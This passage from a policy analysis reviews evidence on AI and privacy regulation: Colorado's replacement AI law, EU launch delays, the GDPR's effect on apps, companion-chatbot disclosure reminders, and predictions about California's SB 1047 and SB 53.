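Colorado's legislature adopted the working group's proposal almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). The new law drops the 2024 Act's duty of reasonable care and annual assessments but keeps duties on transparency, disclosure and record-keeping. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The 2024 Act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

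Many people in the technology industry feared that the 2024 Act would make companies avoid Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Supporters expected it to reduce discrimination. Nobody can test either prediction, because no company ever had to comply.

The uncertainty could still have affected firms. For two years they had to work out what reasonable care required, with no court decisions to help them. Polis repealed the Act 47 days before it was due to start, so any company that had been preparing impact assessments had done work the state no longer required. Some of that work may still be useful, since Goodwin, in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), expects businesses to use AI governance frameworks to show reasonable care under the new law as well. These effects are inferred from the legal timetable. Trade groups and law firms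 have described companies' worries at length, but those descriptions don't measure how much companies spent or which products they held back.

The new law has brought more uncertainty. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that Colorado would publish the final rules only shortly before January 1. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but the promise isn't binding. Enforcement was on hold in October because of xAI's lawsuit, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), but in late November *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave January 1 as the deadline.

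Crenshaw also objects that the state has not published an estimate of compliance costs. The criticism is fair, but a prediction that companies will leave should also be supported with numbers. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI and publishes the results by state, so a researcher could compare Colorado with its neighbours before and after May 2024. If uncertainty discouraged firms from using AI, its use should have grown more slowly in Colorado.

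Delay also harms the people a law is meant to protect. Coloradans will have gone 11 months without either law's protections, from February 2026, when the original Act was due to take effect, to January 2027. Ordinary discrimination law still applies during that period, and nobody knows how many unfair decisions the Act would have prevented.

### AI products that reached the EU late

Several well-known AI products arrived in the EU months after their American release, or not at all. The companies and regulators involved mostly pointed to laws other than the AI Act, which critics often blame. The main ones were the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology platforms.

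| Product | US release | EU release | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that can read images | September 2024 | Not licensed to EU developers | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition |

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, so those duties cannot have directly delayed any of the releases in the table. A company might have held a product back in anticipation of them, but it would have had little reason to hide this, since blaming the law would have helped its lobbying.

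Apple provides the clearest comparison. In June 2024 it said it would not bring Apple Intelligence to the EU that year, arguing that the requirement to work with rivals' products under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, could compromise users' privacy and security. But Mac users in the EU could use Apple Intelligence from October. The AI Act and the GDPR apply to Macs as much as to iPhones, whereas the EU had designated Apple's iPhone and iPad operating systems, but not the Mac's, under the Digital Markets Act. This strongly suggests that Apple delayed the features on iPhones because of that law, though it does not establish that the law required a delay. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, took Apple's decision as a sign that the features would shut out competitors. Language may also explain part of the wait, because Apple added French, German, Italian and Spanish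 in the same update that brought the features to European iPhones.

Meta's case is less clear. Ireland's data protection regulator had asked it to pause plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts. In July 2024, Meta told Axios that it objected to how privacy law was being handled, not to the AI Act. Yet it planned to release its image-reading models in the United Kingdom, where the privacy law is nearly identical. If Meta's account is right, the obstacle was how EU regulators applied the law, or how long they took to explain it, more than what the law said.

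One study measured what happens when people suddenly lose an AI product. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered, while more Italians used tools to get around internet blocks. The study had a good comparison group, but its results may not apply to delayed launches, because people waiting for a product don't yet depend on it.

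Regulators got companies to change their products during these delays. OpenAI gave Italian users more information and a way to object to the use of their data, and Ireland's regulator said Google had improved transparency and user controls before launching Bard. Determining whether these changes protected anyone from harm would require evidence about what users did with the new controls and what happened to their data.

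Since August 2025, researchers have been able to look for delays caused by the AI Act itself. The best evidence would be a model that a company releases in the United Kingdom and Switzerland but withholds from all devices in the EU, citing a specific duty under the Act.

### App exits after the EU's privacy law

The GDPR took effect in May 2018, early enough for economists to study its results. Rebecca Janssen and three co-authors published the best-known estimate in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and reported three main results:

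- About a third of the available apps left the store.
- Launches of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.
- In the long run, the law would reduce total app use, and the value that users get from apps, by about a third.

The first two results compare the store before and after the GDPR. The last comes from an economic model in which developers launch an app only if they expect it to earn more than it costs. In the model, the law raises the cost, so developers launch fewer apps.

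How much users lose when a third of the apps disappear depends on whether people used them. According to the study, developers can't reliably tell in advance which apps will succeed. Suppose that one app in 100 becomes a hit. If launches fall from 1,000 to 500, users lose about five of the ten hits they would have had. If developers could predict the hits, they would drop the 500 weakest ideas and users would lose almost nothing.

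The study's weakness is that it lacks a large comparison group of similar apps that the GDPR didn't affect, because almost any app on the Play Store can reach Europeans. Other changes to the store at about the same time could therefore look like effects of the law.

*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps* (2022), a critique of the study, argues that Google was also removing low-quality apps. It adds that Apple's App Store did not see a similar fall, although the GDPR covered its apps too. It also argues that the EU accounted for less than 20% of revenue, and that a developer who feared the law could have withdrawn an app from Europe and kept selling it everywhere else.

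Apple's store is a useful but imperfect check. Apple charges developers $99 a year, while Google charges a single fee of $25, so Apple probably had fewer abandoned apps to lose. Google's clean-up also explains why old apps disappeared more easily than it explains why fewer new ones launched, unless Google had become stricter about which apps it accepted. *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps* concludes that without more data from Google, it will be nearly impossible to separate the effects of the GDPR from those of the clean-up, for launches as well as exits.

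The fall in the number of apps is therefore well established, but how much of it the GDPR caused is disputed. The estimate of a one-third loss to users is even less certain, because it depends on both the GDPR's disputed role and the economic model. It also leaves out any value people place on their privacy.

*Before and after GDPR* (2021) examined trackers, software that sends user information to other companies. The average app on Google Play contained about as many tracking companies in 2020 as in 2017. The study also found limited compliance with even basic provisions of the law and a lack of enforcement. Tracking might have increased without the GDPR, so the unchanged average does not prove that the law had no effect. But it makes it hard to argue that the loss of apps came with a large improvement in privacy on those that remained.

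The two findings are somewhat hard to reconcile. If many developers could ignore the law without punishment, it is less clear why a third of all apps would have left because of it. Perhaps cautious developers withdrew and careless ones stayed, which would be a perverse result, but neither study shows that this happened.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Companion chatbots are AI systems that can hold human-like conversations and keep up a relationship with a user. Twelve US states have passed laws on them, and all twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Some of the laws also require reminders during long conversations.

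California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), the law requires companies to notify any user if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. An earlier draft would have required these reminders for all users, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. New York requires them for both adults and children.

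Companies may show these notices to many people who don't need them, because adding a line of text costs almost nothing and an injured user can claim at least $1,000 per violation. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) says that SB 243 does not explain how to apply the "reasonable person" test, and suggests that companies may want to display the notice anyway because of possible lawsuits.

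#### The argument that reminders cause harm

In February 2026, two researchers, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, argued in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that mandatory reminders may not work and could hurt some users. Campos-Castillo sets out the reasoning in an interview with Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*:

1. People who feel attached to a chatbot generally already know that it isn't human, and this does not stop them from becoming attached.
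2. Some confide in a chatbot because they think a machine won't judge them. A reminder could encourage them to reveal more, and revealing intimate details tends to strengthen attachment.
3. Users may find comfort in a chatbot and also feel sad that it is artificial. A reminder could make that sadness worse, particularly for someone with nobody else to turn to.
4. In an extreme case, a reminder might increase suicidal thoughts in a person who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality.

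Several studies of chatbot users provide good support for the first step. The rest of the argument combines findings about self-disclosure, loneliness and chatbot use to predict that reminders could cause harm, but it doesn't show that they do. In their opinion paper, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call for more research into the wording and timing of reminders. In the interview, Campos-Castillo cites no case in which a reminder led to self-harm.

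In The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026), a student who uses chatbots said that being reminded would make him "really feel miserable" and lonelier than before. His prediction fits the argument, but he is one person imagining how he would react.

#### What the experiments tested

The closest experiment, reported in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz et al., 2026), tested the effect of labeling a conversation partner as human or AI. University students exchanged answers to personal questions with a partner for 15 minutes. Either real people or a language model had written the partner's answers in advance. The researchers told some participants that the partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of which was true.

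Among 334 participants, average closeness was 4.17 when the partner was labeled human and 3.72 when the partner was labeled AI. The gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is usually considered small. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI also gave answers that were about 8% shorter, but they still felt closer to their partner at the end than at the start.

Defenders of disclosure can cite this result as evidence that an AI label weakens attachment, and critics can cite it as evidence that a label does not prevent attachment. However, the experiment compared people who believed their partner was an AI with people who believed their partner was human. People who open a companion app already believe they are talking to an AI, so the experiment does not measure the effect of reminding them. Each conversation was also a single session between strangers, and Kleinert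 and colleagues excluded people with mental health problems, the group that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about most.

Evidence on whether companion chatbots harm people is mixed. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with the popular companion Replika or play games for three weeks, and found no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions. Both results can be true, since an average across all users can hide harm to a small group. But people who already feel worse may also be more likely to seek that support, which could explain some of their lower well-being.

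#### Replies and a better test

The best reply to the critics is that a notice can stop a company from deceiving people who think they are talking to a human, even if it does nothing for people who already know they are talking to an AI. This supports a notice at the start more than a reminder every three hours. SB 243's reminder also tells children to take a break, which might shorten a long session even if the words "not human" have no effect.

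Other researchers think current disclosure rules require too little. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, argues that a single warning is probably not enough when an app's design encourages frequent and intimate conversations. It recommends safety assessments before companions go on sale. Laestadius would probably agree that notices are a weak remedy. In a statement from her university, UW-Milwaukee, titled *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, she calls it a mistake to assume that reminders will greatly reduce the risks for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot.

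A company could test this by randomly assigning consenting adult users to one of three groups. The first would get no reminders after the notice at the start, the second would be reminded only to take a break, and the third would be reminded that the chatbot isn't human. Researchers would compare loneliness, distress and hours of use over several months, and stop the trial early if any group got worse. State laws that require the reminders would limit where the company could run the trial.

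Comparing states would be less reliable. Nine of the twelve laws take effect in 2027, so researchers could compare outcomes before and after, but every one of them also requires measures for users who express suicidal thoughts. If self-harm fell, researchers could not tell which duty had caused the decline.

California legislators replaced SB 243's three-hour reminder for minors without waiting for evidence about whether it had helped or harmed anyone. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed Adam's Law, which repeals SB 243's special rules for minors, including the reminder, and replaces them with a much longer list of duties. The new duties include requirements that companies that allow children to use their chatbots assess the risks before release and switch off long-term memory by default (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Most of the new duties start in July 2027. The first annual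 reports under SB 243 were due that same month, but they would have given the number of referrals to crisis services without measuring the effects of reminders.

### Checking predictions about California

Opponents of SB 1047 predicted that it would end the release of open-weight models and drive developers out of California. People often repeat both predictions about the state's AI laws in general.

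Nobody can test either prediction on SB 1047 itself because it was vetoed. The objection about open weights was mainly to the shutdown clause in an early version of the bill, which SB 53 lacks. Companies have continued to publish open-weight models since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so California's current law has not ended such releases. Their continuation is little evidence of what the first version of SB 1047 would have done.

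The law could still have a smaller effect, since a developer might publish models that fall just short of 10^26 operations and keep larger ones private. Researchers could look for this by plotting the training compute of open-weight models. An unusual cluster just below the threshold, with a gap above it, would suggest that companies were avoiding the law, much as Nvidia designed chips to fit within export limits. Researchers would need accurate compute figures, though, and would have to rule out cost as the reason companies stopped there.

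In an August 2024 letter, OpenAI warned, as others did, that SB 1047 could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Senator Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. Nearly a year after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic both still have their headquarters in San Francisco.

Headquarters location is a crude measure, because a company could keep its headquarters in California and hire elsewhere. A better test would compare California's share of new AI jobs and startups before and after the law, though housing costs, taxes and investors' preferences also influence where companies go. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, which leaves fewer large states without such laws to compare with California and fewer places where developers could move to avoid them.

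Supporters of SB 53 also predicted that the state would learn from incident reports what was going wrong inside AI companies. The breach of Hugging Face was early evidence against this, since it fell below the reporting threshold. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the reports it receives. Researchers can compare the number of reports with the dozens of recent incidents that the governor's office cited in November. If the summary lists only two or three, the threshold is probably too high, or companies are not reporting what they should.
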